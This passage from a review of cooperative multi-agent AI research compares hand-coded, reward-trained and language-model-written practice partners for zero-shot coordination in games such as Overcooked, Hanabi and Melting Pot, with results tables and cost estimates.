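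It matters more how well an agent's rules match the habits of the people it will play with. Kantack reports that, with human partners, the best earlier rule-based agent, by Eger, Martens and Córdoba, averaged 15 points, and the best earlier learned agent, trained by Hu and colleagues, averaged 15.8. Different people played with each agent, so the gap is weak evidence that the learned agent is better. People also tend to rate rule-based agents as better teammates.

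### Scripted chefs as test partners

Researchers who train partners by reward still test their cooperative agents with hand-coded partners. Yu and colleagues added scripted partners because the models of human play were too narrow. Each script has one or two habits, and those with two split their time evenly between filling pots and delivering soup.

Wang and colleagues reviewed the test partners that researchers had used in Overcooked. Nine projects used models of people, but only two used rule-based partners. They nonetheless judge rule-based partners to be unfamiliar to the cooperator, varied, and a good match for the partners it will meet in use. Among the other existing test partners, they judge only human players to meet all three criteria.

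A hand-coded partner isn't necessarily unfamiliar, though. Yu and colleagues used event counts to compare their scripts with trained partners. The two differed widely in Distant Tomato, but their averages were close in Coordination Ring, at 0.72 for scripts and 0.59 for trained partners.

Scripts are especially useful for working out why a cooperator fails. Teiletche and colleagues wrote four chefs for a large kitchen where someone has to switch on the pot:

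- Fill Only fetches onions and puts them in the pot.
- Fill and Start does the same and also switches on the pot.
- Fetch and Serve only fetches dishes and delivers soup.
- Wait and Serve waits at the pot until the soup is ready, then serves it.

The table shows the average reward that four kinds of cooperator earned with each chef, depending on the pool they had trained with. The reward includes points for subtasks, so the scores don't directly measure the number of soups. CoMeDi builds a pool by adding partners that do badly with the existing ones.

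| Scripted chef | Self-play pool | MEP pool | CoMeDi pool | Model-written pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill Only | 12 | 17 | 11 | 36 |
| Fill and Start | 242 | 113 | 81 | 341 |
| Fetch and Serve | 0 | 2 | 141 | 53 |
| Wait and Serve | 0 | 2 | 112 | 53 |

Neither of the serving chefs ever touches an onion, so a score of zero suggests that the cooperator doesn't fetch onions either. Teiletche and colleagues counted subtasks and confirmed that the self-play cooperators put no onions in the pot with any of the four chefs. Their training partners had mostly fetched the onions, so the cooperators had rarely needed to.

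The two filling chefs differ by one instruction, so comparing them is almost a controlled experiment. When the partner switches on the pot, cooperators from all four pools improve sharply, with the self-play cooperators' average rising from 12 to 242. The results vary widely between training runs, but much of the problem with Fill Only seems to be that nobody starts the soup. Such a clean comparison would be hard to get by changing a reward and retraining, because the new partner might differ in other ways as well.

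### Teammates written by other people

A team that writes its own test partners also chooses what its cooperator has to handle, so a test is more convincing if someone else programs the partners. Teiletche and colleagues settled on their scripts in advance and never showed them to the language model that wrote their training partners. But the tomato scripts that Yu and colleagues wrote had a preference that their training rewards already covered.

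Researchers studied this problem as ad hoc teamwork before "zero-shot coordination" became a common term. In 2010, Stone, Kaminka, Kraus and Rosenschein described an agent that has to join a team without agreeing on anything with its teammates beforehand. In drop-in contests at RoboCup, an annual robot football competition, robots programmed by different teams played on the same side.

Much of the early research used pursuit, a game in which several agents chase prey on a grid. As Walton-Rivers and colleagues describe it, Barrett, Stone and Kraus in 2011 gave an agent an exact copy of its teammates' fixed strategy, which it used to simulate what would happen after each possible move. The agent did poorly when the copy didn't match how the teammates behaved.

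Walton-Rivers and colleagues tried the same idea in Hanabi. Their search agent averaged 10.74 points when it had copies of its teammates' rules and 5.9 when it had no model of them. Its advantage was clearest with Flawed, an agent that makes risky plays unless its teammates give it the right hints. The informed agent averaged 4.82 points with Flawed, while no other agent got more than 3.26. A readable policy can therefore help a cooperator as well as a researcher, but only if the cooperator knows which policy its partner follows, and it usually doesn't when the partner is a stranger.

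The seven Hanabi teammates also show how a shared set of test partners can grow. Osawa wrote two, van den Bergh and colleagues wrote one, and Walton-Rivers and colleagues added four, including the random one. Canaan and colleagues used all seven in 2020, and Jeon and Kim used all but the random one in 2023. Neither team designed these partners to suit its own learned agents.

### Too few behaviours

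Wang and colleagues object that hand-written rules may not be varied enough and are hard to write for complex games. Four scripts give four behaviours, while a designer can sample as many reward weights as the available compute allows.

This matters most when scripts are training partners. Canaan and colleagues trained a Rainbow agent with only the rule-based agent IGGI as its partner. The trained agent averaged 11.01 points with IGGI, 2.08 with Outer, another rule-based agent, and 0.37 with a copy of itself. They suggest that IGGI is too predictable for a partner to learn much from it. IGGI acts only on what it knows for certain, so it never plays a wrong card after a misleading hint, and its partner never learns to avoid giving misleading hints.

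An agent that trained with all seven partners did much better, scoring 16.31 with IGGI and 13.67 with Outer, even though it spent only a seventh of its training with each. It still averaged only 5.62 with a copy of itself. But the agents had no memory beyond the last move, so they had little chance to work out who they were playing with. A cooperator with a memory, like the one Yu and colleagues trained, might benefit more from training with the same partners.

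One answer to the objection is to have a computer assemble partners from hand-written rules. The six agents that Jeon and Kim tested draw on 18 rules. Choosing and ordering five of them gives more than a million possible lists, although many would play badly or alike. *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* used a search modelled on evolution to find rule lists that score well. Canaan and colleagues note that later work extended the search to look for agents that behave differently from one another.

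Kantack gave the rules adjustable weights. Cyclone scores each legal move on twelve factors, such as playing a card that fits or discarding one that the team can spare. It multiplies the chance of each one happening by its weight and adds the results. Suppose a successful play has a weight of 1 and a safe discard has a weight of 0.1. A card that has a 50 percent chance of fitting and is certainly safe to discard then scores 0.5 as a play and 0.1 as a discard, so Cyclone plays it. If the weight on discarding were 0.6, Cyclone would discard it.

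These weights look much like the event weights in a behaviour-preferring reward, but Cyclone applies them directly to its next move, so changing them takes effect without retraining. Kantack used this to make three versions: one that imitates his own play, one that plays well with copies of itself, and one that complements the imitation. The imitation chose the same move as Kantack in 64.2 percent of 376 recorded decisions. Cyclone later averaged 16.5 points with 21 people in a 2021 contest. However, its behaviour is harder to predict by reading than an ordered list's, because its twelve weights can favour different moves.

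### Situations the rules don't cover

The other common objection is that scripts fail in situations their programmer didn't expect. IGGI's published rules contain an example. If its partner holds no useful cards and IGGI knows nothing about its own, it can't give its usual hint or play a card. It can't discard either if the team has all eight tokens, because the game forbids it. In a two-player game, this happens on the first move whenever the partner starts without a 1, which is about 15 percent of the time. None of IGGI's five rules then applies, so the software's default determines its move. If the default is a random legal move, IGGI could lose a life after all. Piers avoids this gap because it can give a random hint.

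The tomato chef's script defaults to a random walk. This keeps the chef from freezing, but a person with nothing to do would probably fetch a dish.

Gaps in a script are harder to avoid in bigger games. *DuoCook* (2026) uses a pair of scripted players to measure how difficult its cooking game is. The players read the exact state of the game and follow fixed priorities, delivering if possible, then washing, then plating, and so on. They prefer different stations, and each skips any station the other has claimed. They completed only 20.2 percent of orders across 20 maps and made no correct delivery on six of them. The designers didn't adjust the script to each map, and they intended it as a reference point rather than the best possible player. Still, the result shows that a sensible list of priorities can perform poorly when the layout changes.

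Readable rules can also be ambiguous. When Canaan and colleagues rewrote the van den Bergh agent, their version averaged 16.12 points when paired with a copy of itself, while the older version averaged 13.39, even though both followed the same published description. A rule such as "play a safe card" leaves open whether the agent should consider what earlier hints rule out, and a rule for giving hints may not specify which of two equally good hints to give. Researchers can avoid this problem by sharing their code, as Canaan and colleagues did.

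When a behaviour must be guaranteed, a programmer can test a hand-written policy for gaps and fix them by adding rules. A trained policy can be tested too, but fixing a gap may mean changing the reward and retraining, with no assurance that the rest of the partner's behaviour will stay the same.

The criticism that scripted partners don't adapt is harder to answer. *NestRL* (2026) tests agents in a foraging game where they have to act together to collect food. Agents trained with three non-adaptive specialists succeeded 93 to 95 percent of the time with non-adaptive partners. With partners that adapt to their teammate, the best of these agents succeeded only 58 percent of the time, while an agent trained with adaptive partners succeeded 86 percent of the time. Partners trained by reward can have the same weakness, since the theorem behind hidden-utility self-play covers only non-adaptive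 behaviour.

A script can respond to its teammate to some extent. Outer keeps track of what other players already know so it doesn't repeat hints, and one of the test partners in the landmark game heads for whichever landmark is closest to its teammate. But these rules never change during play. To write a partner that drops a habit that isn't working, the programmer has to decide in advance what counts as failure and what the partner should try next.

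## The case for letting a language model write the partner

A person has to think of each scripted partner and then program it, so hand-written pools tend to be small. A language model given a description of the game can propose styles of play and write a reward or a program for each one. It can also play the partner itself, choosing moves as the game goes on.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that a designer who writes a reward has to turn every concept into a number, while a sentence can state the concept directly. The same sentence about efficient teamwork can also apply in a warehouse or a kitchen, whereas event weights are specific to one game. The argument also suits practice partners well, since people already describe each other's habits in words. But the language model still has to turn the sentence into numbers, and someone has to check that the trained partner matches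 the sentence.

### Turning a description into a reward

*LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SemDiv. In each round, a language model describes a new way to coordinate, taking into account the behaviours it has already described, and translates the description into a reward function. Reinforcement learning then trains a teammate to maximise that reward. SemDiv accepts the teammate only if its behaviour is meaningful, new and consistent with the description. The agents then learn a policy for working with it.

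Hidden-utility self-play draws reward weights at random and trains a partner on them, so the partner's behaviour is known only after training. SemDiv instead starts with a behaviour that somebody might want, trains a partner to produce it, and rejects the partner if it learned something else. A bad reward therefore wastes a training run, but the cooperator shouldn't end up training with the wrong partner.

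SemDiv also differs from ordinary population play, which trains one cooperator to handle every partner. SemDiv agents develop several specialised policies, and a language model reasons about which one best fits a new partner.

Li and colleagues tested SemDiv in four games, with five unfamiliar teammates in each. It coordinated better than the methods they compared it with and produced teammates with behaviours that those methods never reached. They conclude that variety in meaning matters more than variety produced by the training algorithm alone. However, SemDiv combines written descriptions, a check on each teammate, specialised policies and a language model that chooses between them, so its overall success doesn't show how much the written rewards contributed.

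A language model can also repair a reward that fails. In *CRAFT* (2025), a method for teaching robots to coordinate, a language model splits a task into subtasks and writes reward code for each. After training, a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, judges whether the robots succeeded. If they didn't, a second vision-language model suggests changes to the reward and the robots train again.

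### How PopGen writes a pool of partners

Teiletche and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CRAFT, developed PopGen, which repairs programs with a loop similar to CRAFT's. A language model first writes descriptions of different partners, then writes a program for each description.

In the first stage, the model reads a description of the game and proposes behaviours, such as a chef who specialises in carrying onions to the pot. If it answers the same request many times independently, the proposals are good but repetitive. Teiletche and colleagues instead request five at a time and have the model state how probable each one is, which encourages less obvious answers. They collect 60 proposals, twice as many as they need, and the model merges them into 30 behaviours.

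To measure how varied a set is, they convert each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Each embedding e has length 1, and the distance between descriptions k and l is

√(2(1 − e_k · e_l)).

The diversity of the set is the average distance between all pairs of embeddings. The distance is 0 for identical embeddings and about 1.41 for embeddings at right angles. Another language model gives each description three grades from 0 to 5, for whether a real player might play that way, whether the behaviour is relevant to the game, and whether it is specific enough to recognise. The three grades add up to a quality score of at most 15.

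| How the model generates 30 behaviours | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, with no record of the others | 0.446 | 14.45 |
| Five at a time, with probabilities | 0.726 | 12.03 |
| PopGen: the same, with extra proposals and a final selection | 0.728 | 12.74 |

PopGen's descriptions were 30 percent more diverse than those written with SemDiv's method, but their quality was 6 percent lower. These averages match the detailed scores for football, a StarCraft battle, and two of the games in which the researchers later trained cooperators. In the cooking game, the final selection barely changed diversity (0.613 with it, 0.612 without) and slightly lowered quality.

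Text distance is also an indirect measure of how partners play. Teiletche and colleagues criticise earlier methods for treating two chefs as different because they take different paths, even if both only carry onions. An embedding could similarly place two descriptions of an onion carrier far apart because they are worded differently.

The second stage turns each description into a Python program through a loop:

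1. A language model writes a program that maps what the partner observes to an action.
2. The program plays several games from different starting positions, alongside a fixed scripted teammate.
3. A vision-language model judges each game from the recorded states and screenshots. It decides whether the program showed the described behaviour and gives its reasons.
4. If adherence is high enough, the loop ends. Otherwise a second model, the advisor, reads the program and the judge's reasons, diagnoses the problem and suggests changes for the next attempt.

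The loop stops after five attempts at most and returns the program with the highest adherence, even if that program never reached the target.

Teiletche and colleagues give an example from Level-Based Foraging, a game in which two agents collect food on a grid. Each agent and each piece of food has a level, and the agents can pick up food only if their combined levels are high enough. With the advisor's comments, the language model corrected a program that had swapped north and south. It also made the partner consider which way its teammate was moving and head for a free square beside the food. Without the comments, the model added an instruction to pick up food but no check that the teammate was close enough to help. The program also calculated the teammate's direction but never used it.

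This is one example that the researchers chose, but it shows why programs are convenient to repair. Swapped directions are a mistake in a particular line that can be corrected, whereas a trained network has no such line.

On the starting positions used in the loop, average adherence rose from 57.2 percent on the first attempt to 80.3 percent on the best one. On ten new positions, it rose from 56.7 to 66.3 percent. Part of the larger gain is probably luck, since choosing the best of several noisy scores favours programs that happened to do well on the positions used to score them. The loop helped most in the cooking game, where adherence on new positions rose from 41.3 to 63.3 percent.

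### Programs and rewards from the same descriptions

Teiletche and colleagues also directly compared having a language model write programs with having it write rewards. They gave the model a set of behaviour descriptions and had it write a program for each behaviour. They also had it write a reward for each behaviour, as in SemDiv, and trained a partner on each reward with reinforcement learning. Both methods had up to five attempts.

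The experiments used the landmark game, the cooking game, Level-Based Foraging and Predator-Prey. In Predator-Prey, two agents can each catch rabbits for 0.5 points or work together to catch a stag for 2. The table gives adherence on new starting positions.

| Game | Programs | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 61.0% | 12.5% |
| Landmark game | 66.7% | 49.3% |
| Predator-Prey | 74.0% | 71.0% |
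| Cooking game | 63.3% | 40.7% |
| Average | 66.3% | 43.4% |

These figures come from the researchers' table of adherence scores. Their running text gives a slightly different average for programs, 63.8 percent.

Programs did better than rewards in every game, though only slightly in Predator-Prey. Much of the gap comes from Foraging, without which the averages would be 68.0 percent for programs and 53.7 percent for rewards. Teiletche and colleagues suggest that small changes to a reward often fail to separate a few discrete actions, which would explain why rewards did worst in the two games played on a grid.

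Programs did better than rewards even before any repairs, averaging 56.7 percent on the first attempt compared with 37.2 percent. Repairs are also much quicker with programs, because a new program takes about 8 seconds to write, while a new reward needs about 48 minutes of training.

The researchers then trained a cooperator with each group of partners and tested it with scripted partners it had not trained with. Cooperators that had trained with programs scored higher in all four games. Training with the reward-trained partners lowered scores most in foraging and cooking, the games with the widest gaps in adherence.

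The comparison is somewhat unfair to SemDiv because Teiletche and colleagues had to keep behaviours that the reward-trained partners failed to learn, so that both sides had the same set. SemDiv's own check would presumably have rejected many of the foraging partners. The 12.5 percent figure matters to a designer who needs a particular behaviour, but if the designer only needs a varied pool, a reward that fails mainly wastes computing time.

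The judging is also open to doubt because the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the programs and judged them. Its instructions also allow it to pass a partner that makes a clear effort but can't complete the behaviour because of its teammate or the game. This is reasonable for a tomato chef whose teammate keeps filling the pots with onions, but it may favour programs, since a program that walks to the right place and waits looks more purposeful than a half-trained network that wanders. People would need to judge some of the same games to settle this.

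### What the cooperators gained

In PopGen, the partners are programs, but the cooperator is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on the game's own reward. The most successful method in these experiments therefore combines the two approaches. This makes sense because the game's score already measures what a cooperator should achieve, whereas someone would have to invent a score for a partner's habits.

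Each cooperator practised with four partners and played with the difficult ones more often. The training method ranked the partners by the cooperator's recent scores with them and picked each in proportion to its rank, so the hardest appeared in 40 percent of games and the easiest in 10 percent.

Teiletche and colleagues compared these cooperators with others trained on self-play, fictitious co-play (Strouse and colleagues' method), MEP and CoMeDi pools. The table shows rewards with four unfamiliar scripted partners per game, averaged over five runs. The last two columns include only the reward with the partner that each cooperator did worst with.

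| Game | PopGen, all partners | Best other method, all partners | PopGen, worst partner | Best other method, worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark game | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Predator-Prey | 1.59 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| Cooking game | 120.9 | 86.3 | 31.2 | 11.2 |

PopGen's lead is clearest in Predator-Prey, where it is large compared with the variation between runs. Its lead in foraging is smaller but fairly consistent across partners. In the landmark game, the difference between PopGen and CoMeDi is well within the variation between runs.

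The cooking result depends on one partner, Fill and Start. PopGen's cooperators did far better with it than CoMeDi's did. With the other three scripted chefs, PopGen's cooperators averaged 47 points and CoMeDi's 88. PopGen's score also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 59 points. The language model writes a new set of partners for each run, and some sets evidently prepare a cooperator much better than others.

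Teiletche and colleagues also tested how many behaviours a pool needs. They kept the pool at eight partners in the cooking game but varied the number of different programs from one to eight, using copies to fill the remaining places. With one or two programs, every cooperator scored close to zero with at least one stranger. Results with the worst partner improved sharply from three programs onwards. Adding a fourth raised the average reward by 34 percent, and adding more brought little improvement.

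This weakens one argument for using a language model. If four well-chosen behaviours are enough, a person could write them in an afternoon. The model is more useful when the game has many possible roles or when nobody knows in advance which behaviours to choose.

All the strangers in these tests were scripts with fixed habits. For a cooperator trained with programs, other programs may be easier to predict than learned partners, let alone people. Hiding the test scripts from the language model prevents direct copying, but the training and test partners still work in similar ways. No people took part, and the researchers say a human study is still necessary. They also didn't compare PopGen with hidden-utility self-play, the main method for making partners from event rewards.

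### Letting the model write the cooperator too

In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the cooperator as well. The program has two sets of if-then rules, one to predict what the partner will do next and one to choose a response. For example, if the rules predict that the partner will fetch an onion, the cooperator might get a dish.

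After each trial, a language model reads a log of the game, looks for the rule that hurt the team's score most, and proposes a change to only that rule. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well. The team's score guides these revisions, so nobody has to judge whether the program matches a description.

Zhang and colleagues tested the cooperator in five kitchens, in each of the two starting positions, against eight other methods. It had the highest average score in eight of the ten cases, leading the runner-up by 6 to 18 points. Both exceptions were in Forced Coordination, where neither chef can make a soup alone. In one position, it scored 35.6 points, while a population-based method scored 61.3. The reported overall improvement of 35.4 percent is relative to the average of the other methods, some of them weak, so it overstates the lead over the best ones.

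Still, the results show that a cooperator doesn't have to be a trained network. The program is also readable, and it can respond quickly because it doesn't need the language model during play.

However, a partner written by a language model may coordinate poorly with programs it wasn't written alongside. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested programs by several leading models in nine small games. Each model wrote a program for both players at once. The two halves of a program usually worked well together, but halves from different programs often clashed, even when the same model had written both.

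The models often relied on alphabetical order, but their orderings sometimes differed. In one game, a player uses a lamp to tell the other whether there is a cat or a dog. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", although "off" comes first in the alphabet, so a lit lamp meant a cat. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so it meant a dog. In German, the order of the animals is reversed because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

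Programs written by one model may follow conflicting conventions, which could help in a practice pool because a cooperator that meets all of them can benefit from watching its partner. A fixed convention is a defect in the cooperator itself, though. This is another reason to let the model write the partners and train the cooperator by reward, at least unless a model-written cooperator is also revised through play with suitable partners.

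### A language model as the partner

Teiletche and colleagues also tried the remaining option, which is to describe the partner's behaviour to a language model and let the model choose the partner's moves. On new starting positions, these partners averaged 49.2 percent adherence, between the reward-trained partners and the programs. They did best of all in Predator-Prey, with 93.3 percent, but reached only 25.4 percent in foraging. They are also slow, taking 110 seconds per game, compared with about 10 for a program.

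One way to reduce the delay is to have the language model choose larger steps, such as picking up a plate, and let an ordinary planning program work out the moves. Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) did this in Steakhouse, a more complicated cooking game, in *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication*. Their model can also send its teammate a message, which would be hard to script. They note that putting communication and personality into partner programs remains an open problem.

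Their method, PLAN-QD, searches for prompts that make pairs of model-controlled chefs behave differently. The designer first chooses what should vary. In this case it was how evenly the two chefs shared three jobs: grilling meat, chopping onions and serving. These measures define a grid of possible behaviours, and the search tries to fill as many cells as it can:

1. It takes a pair of prompts already in the grid, starting from an initial pair.
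2. A second language model rewrites them to push the pair in a random direction, for example towards the first chef serving more.
3. The two chefs play four games, and the middle result determines their cell.
4. The new prompts stay if the cell was empty or if they scored higher than the pair already in it.

Suppose a pair of chefs splits the serving evenly. A rewritten prompt tells the first chef to take pride in every plate that leaves the kitchen, and that chef then serves six more dishes than the other. The new pair goes in a different cell, and later rewrites can start from that pair.

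The designer therefore chooses measures much as they would choose event features for a reward, but doesn't have to set a weight for each event. After 100 trials in the open kitchen without messages, PLAN-QD's prompts filled 35.3 percent of the cells, averaged over pairs of the chosen measures. When a model instead wrote 100 variations of the first prompts, those filled 29.8 percent. The difference was larger in a kitchen that forces the chefs to cooperate, where PLAN-QD filled 13.2 percent and the variations filled 5.8 percent. Some of the extreme divisions of labour that Srikanth and colleagues saw in people appeared only among the PLAN-QD pairs.

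The researchers recruited 54 people to play in pairs, some talking over a video call and some unable to communicate. In each of four kitchens, they checked whether communication raised or lowered four measures of teamwork. In 12 of the 16 cases, the effect was in the same direction for model-controlled pairs as for human pairs. In the kitchen that forces cooperation, for instance, communication raised the score by 24.6 percent for people and 37.2 percent for the models.

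Random guessing would match at least 12 of the 16 cases about 4 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive. But the cases aren't independent, because the same teams supply all four measures. Communication also had no statistically significant effect on people's scores in any single kitchen, so some of the human trends the models matched may be noise.

Other researchers keep the language model's judgement but reduce the computation it needs. *Distilling Task-Level Coordination Policies for Generalizable Multi-Agent Cooperation* uses large models before deployment to produce examples of good teamwork, then trains small, fast agents on them. These agents matched reinforcement learning methods in cooking and foraging and made fewer wrong or redundant moves. They also worked in larger layouts and new team sizes without retraining. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Foresighted AI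 Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, used small language models that simulate several possible futures before each move. Their agent beat the comparison methods when playing with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, and it improved with more computing time.

### Do language models coordinate well with strangers?

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* gives reasons for caution about using a language model as a stand-in for a human partner, even though such models are trained on a great deal of text about how people cooperate. Besides the programs, the researchers tested models that chose their own moves. The problem is clearest in the cat and dog game.

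The first player sees the animal and the second has to guess it. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can switch on a light without losing points, but the players have never agreed on what it means. The first player can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal. That guarantees a total of 5, while guessing from a signal with no agreed meaning averages 0. Either player can also stop the game, which earns the team a point or less.

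Strangers should therefore remove the wall, but pairs of different models mostly averaged well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, which worked when it played with itself, but GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. In its written reasoning, each model treated its own choice as the natural one.

Greater capability didn't reliably help. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, correctly removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always switched on the light. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

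Small changes in wording also altered how the models played. Some behaved differently when the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with "red" and "blue", or translated the rules into German. When they told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent. A designer who uses a language model as a practice partner may therefore get a different partner after rewording the instructions, whereas a program's conventions stay the same until someone edits the code.

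The models did much better in a hinting game in which players can work out what a hint means by reasoning about why their partner chose it. When the models chose moves directly, they scored about as well as people and used the same strategies. The programs they wrote did poorly because the programs resorted to sorting the cards or counting positions. Having the model choose moves directly therefore seems most useful when a partner has to interpret meaning as a person would.

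The researchers also gave every agent the same short set of principles, such as avoiding any signal that could equally mean the opposite. With these principles, the models consistently removed the wall in the cat and dog game. The principles helped programs less and made some agents too cautious. In games where the players had time to build a convention together, agents kept choosing the safe option instead. Developers must also agree on the principles beforehand, and a human partner won't have read them.

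## What each approach costs to build and to extend

Rewards, hand-written programs and language models can all produce a chef who prefers tomatoes, so a designer may want the cheapest. In ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues make the most direct claim about which one that is. They rate seven kinds of test partner on cost (the work and money required) and extendability (how well the partners carry over to new scenarios).

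| Test partner | Cost | Extendability |
|---|---|---|
| People | High | Not rated |
| Models that imitate people | Medium | Weak |
| Self-play agents | Low | Strong |
| Cooperators trained by other methods | Low | Moderate |
| Hand-coded partners | High | Weak |
| Untrained agents that move at random | Low | Strong |
| ZSC-Eval's reward-specified partners | Low | Strong |

Hand-coded partners are the only approach rated as both taking a lot of effort to build and being hard to extend. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that rewards take less effort to write than policies. But they timed neither method, so the ratings rest on their judgement, including their judgement of their own method.

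The cost labels are also broad, giving a scripted chef the same rating as human partners. Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people for their human study and paid each 58.79 yuan for 14 one-minute games, or about 8,900 yuan in total. Another team would have to pay again to test new agents with people, but a scripted chef can play any number of games once someone has written it.

### Where the effort goes

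Building a partner involves several kinds of work, and each approach saves on different ones.

| Work | Reward | Hand-written program | Program by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the game | Needed | Needed | Partly left to the model |
| Connecting to the game | Code that detects events | Access to the game's state, movement routines | Access to the game's state, a written description of the game |
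| Writing each partner | A few weights | A whole program | Seconds of model time |
| Fixing mistakes | Change the reward and retrain | Edit the program | The model edits the program |
| Computing | A training run per partner | Almost none | Model calls and some test games |
| Checking the result | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Designers need to understand the game whether they specify a reward or hand-code a policy. To include an event for placing tomatoes in the reward, a designer must already suspect that partners will handle tomatoes differently, and a programmer needs the same insight to write a script that places them. Specifying a reward only saves the designer from working out how a chef should move around the kitchen to place tomatoes.

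Both approaches also need a connection to the game. A reward can only be given for events that the game reports, and a script can only fetch a tomato if it has the tomato's location. Someone has to build this connection once for each game, and every partner can then use it. When players see only an image of the game, the connection takes more work for a script, which needs a list of objects and positions, than for a network, which can learn from the image.

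How much work it saves to specify a reward instead of hand-coding a policy depends on the game. Wang and colleagues have a good case for rewards in football, where each reward consists of just four weights. Passing, catching and shooting are each weighted −5, 0 or 1, and scoring a goal is weighted 1 or 5, which allows 54 different rewards. To hand-code a player that avoids passing, a programmer would have to decide where it runs, when it shoots and how it gets past a defender, using 19 possible actions. In the cooking game, a hand-coded tomato chef takes a few lines of code once a path-finding routine exists.

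Programs can still grow long in simple games. In one repair that Teiletche and colleagues describe, the language model added 98 lines to a food-collecting partner's program and removed 72. A person could make the same edits, but they would take far longer than changing a reward weight.

Once the events and their possible weights are in place, hidden-utility self-play can draw a hundred rewards with no more human effort than ten. A programmer has to write or adapt a script for each new hand-coded partner. Random weights also reduce checking because nobody intended a particular behaviour, but a designer who wants one specific partner still has to check that it behaves as intended.

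### Five minutes or 29 hours

Teiletche and colleagues found that a language model took an average of 8.1 seconds to write a program for one behaviour, while training a partner on a model-written reward took an average of 2,878.6 seconds, or about 48 minutes. They left a StarCraft battle out of these averages because its slow game engine accounted for most of the time.

Suppose a designer wants 36 partners, the size of the pools that Yu and colleagues used, and makes them one after another.

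| Time for 36 partners | Programs | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or training, one attempt each | 5 minutes | 29 hours |
| Writing or training, five attempts each | 24 minutes | 6 days |
| Playing ten games with each finished partner | 59 minutes | 70 minutes |

PopGen's repair loop allows at most five attempts, and many partners need fewer. The last row uses the measured time per game, 9.8 seconds for a program and 11.7 for a trained network. With one attempt each, writing programs is about 355 times as fast as training on rewards. If the designer also plays ten games with each partner, the totals are about 64 minutes for programs and 30 hours for trained networks, so programs are only about 28 times as fast. The time a judge needs to assess the games would narrow the gap further.

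A designer with enough machines could train all 36 partners at once in 48 minutes, though the total computing would be the same. The wait matters most while the designer is still trying out ideas, because each change to a reward takes another 48 minutes to test. For a small, settled pool, the difference matters less. Teiletche and colleagues trained their own cooperators with four programs, which take about half a minute to write. Training with four rewards, one after another, would take just over three hours.

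These timings describe one team's games and equipment, so they don't show how many hours hidden-utility self-play would take. For that method, Yu and colleagues trained 36 preference partners for each kitchen, which took 360 million timesteps in all, or 900,000 games. Half of those games trained partners that the filter then discarded. The task-reward partners in the pool needed training as well.

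The researchers then trained each cooperator for 100 million timesteps with each of five random seeds, or 500 million in total. Hand-written partners would have saved the earlier 360 million timesteps but would not have reduced this 500 million. Yu and colleagues call the computing needed for a varied pool a major limitation. They suggest reusing parts of already trained policies or using human data to choose more promising rewards.

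Making test partners can take more computing than training the cooperator. Wang and colleagues trained 176 candidates for one kitchen, Coordination Ring, and tested cooperators with 20 partners. If each candidate took 10 million timesteps, as in hidden-utility self-play, the total would be 1.76 billion, compared with 100 million for a cooperator that trains with their largest pools.

It's hard to call this cost low unless machine time is cheap or many people share the result. Both conditions are partly met here. Wang and colleagues used machines with one or two consumer graphics cards, and they released the toolkit so that other researchers don't have to start from scratch. But programmers can release hand-coded scripts too, so sharing doesn't favour reward specification.

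### How Melting Pot combines rewards and code

The largest effort to train test partners with rewards also used hand-written code. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of 21 games for two to sixteen players, some cooperative and others competitive or a mix of the two. The researchers compare building a new test environment to building a new computer game. Putting unfamiliar players into an existing game also creates a new test, and reinforcement learning can produce those players with less human labour. The researchers made more than 80 tests this way.

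The players, called bots, were built in three steps: specification, training and quality control. To specify a bot, a designer starts with the desired behaviour and looks for game events to reward. In Capture the Flag, for example, a bot earns 1 point for zapping an opponent, 2 for zapping the opponent carrying the flag, 3 for returning a dropped flag, 5 for picking up the other team's flag and 25 for capturing it. It loses 25 if the other team captures a flag.

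Leibo and colleagues say that such rewards are often easy to write because they can use information from the game's events that the players can't see. A bot sees only a small image of its surroundings, but its reward can depend on who zapped whom anywhere on the map. Such a reward also makes the bot's task much easier than that of the agents under test, which have to learn from the image and the game's own score.

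For behaviours that were too difficult to express as a single reward, the team used a method called Puppet. They trained one network to pursue several simple goals, each tied to a game event. The network received the current goal as an extra input. During training, the goal switched at random intervals, and the network earned reward for following it. A short Python program then chose the goals during play.

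Clean Up shows how this works. Seven players earn points by eating apples, which grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. One bot cleans only when others do. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe a version that waits for two other cleaners, which amounts to this rule:

```
if at least two other players are cleaning:
    goal = clean the river
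else:
    goal = eat apples
```

The network does the hard part by turning an image into movements that clean a river. The code checks the condition, which would be awkward to express as a reward. A designer could try rewarding the bot for cleaning only when two others are also cleaning, but couldn't be sure that it would learn to watch for them.

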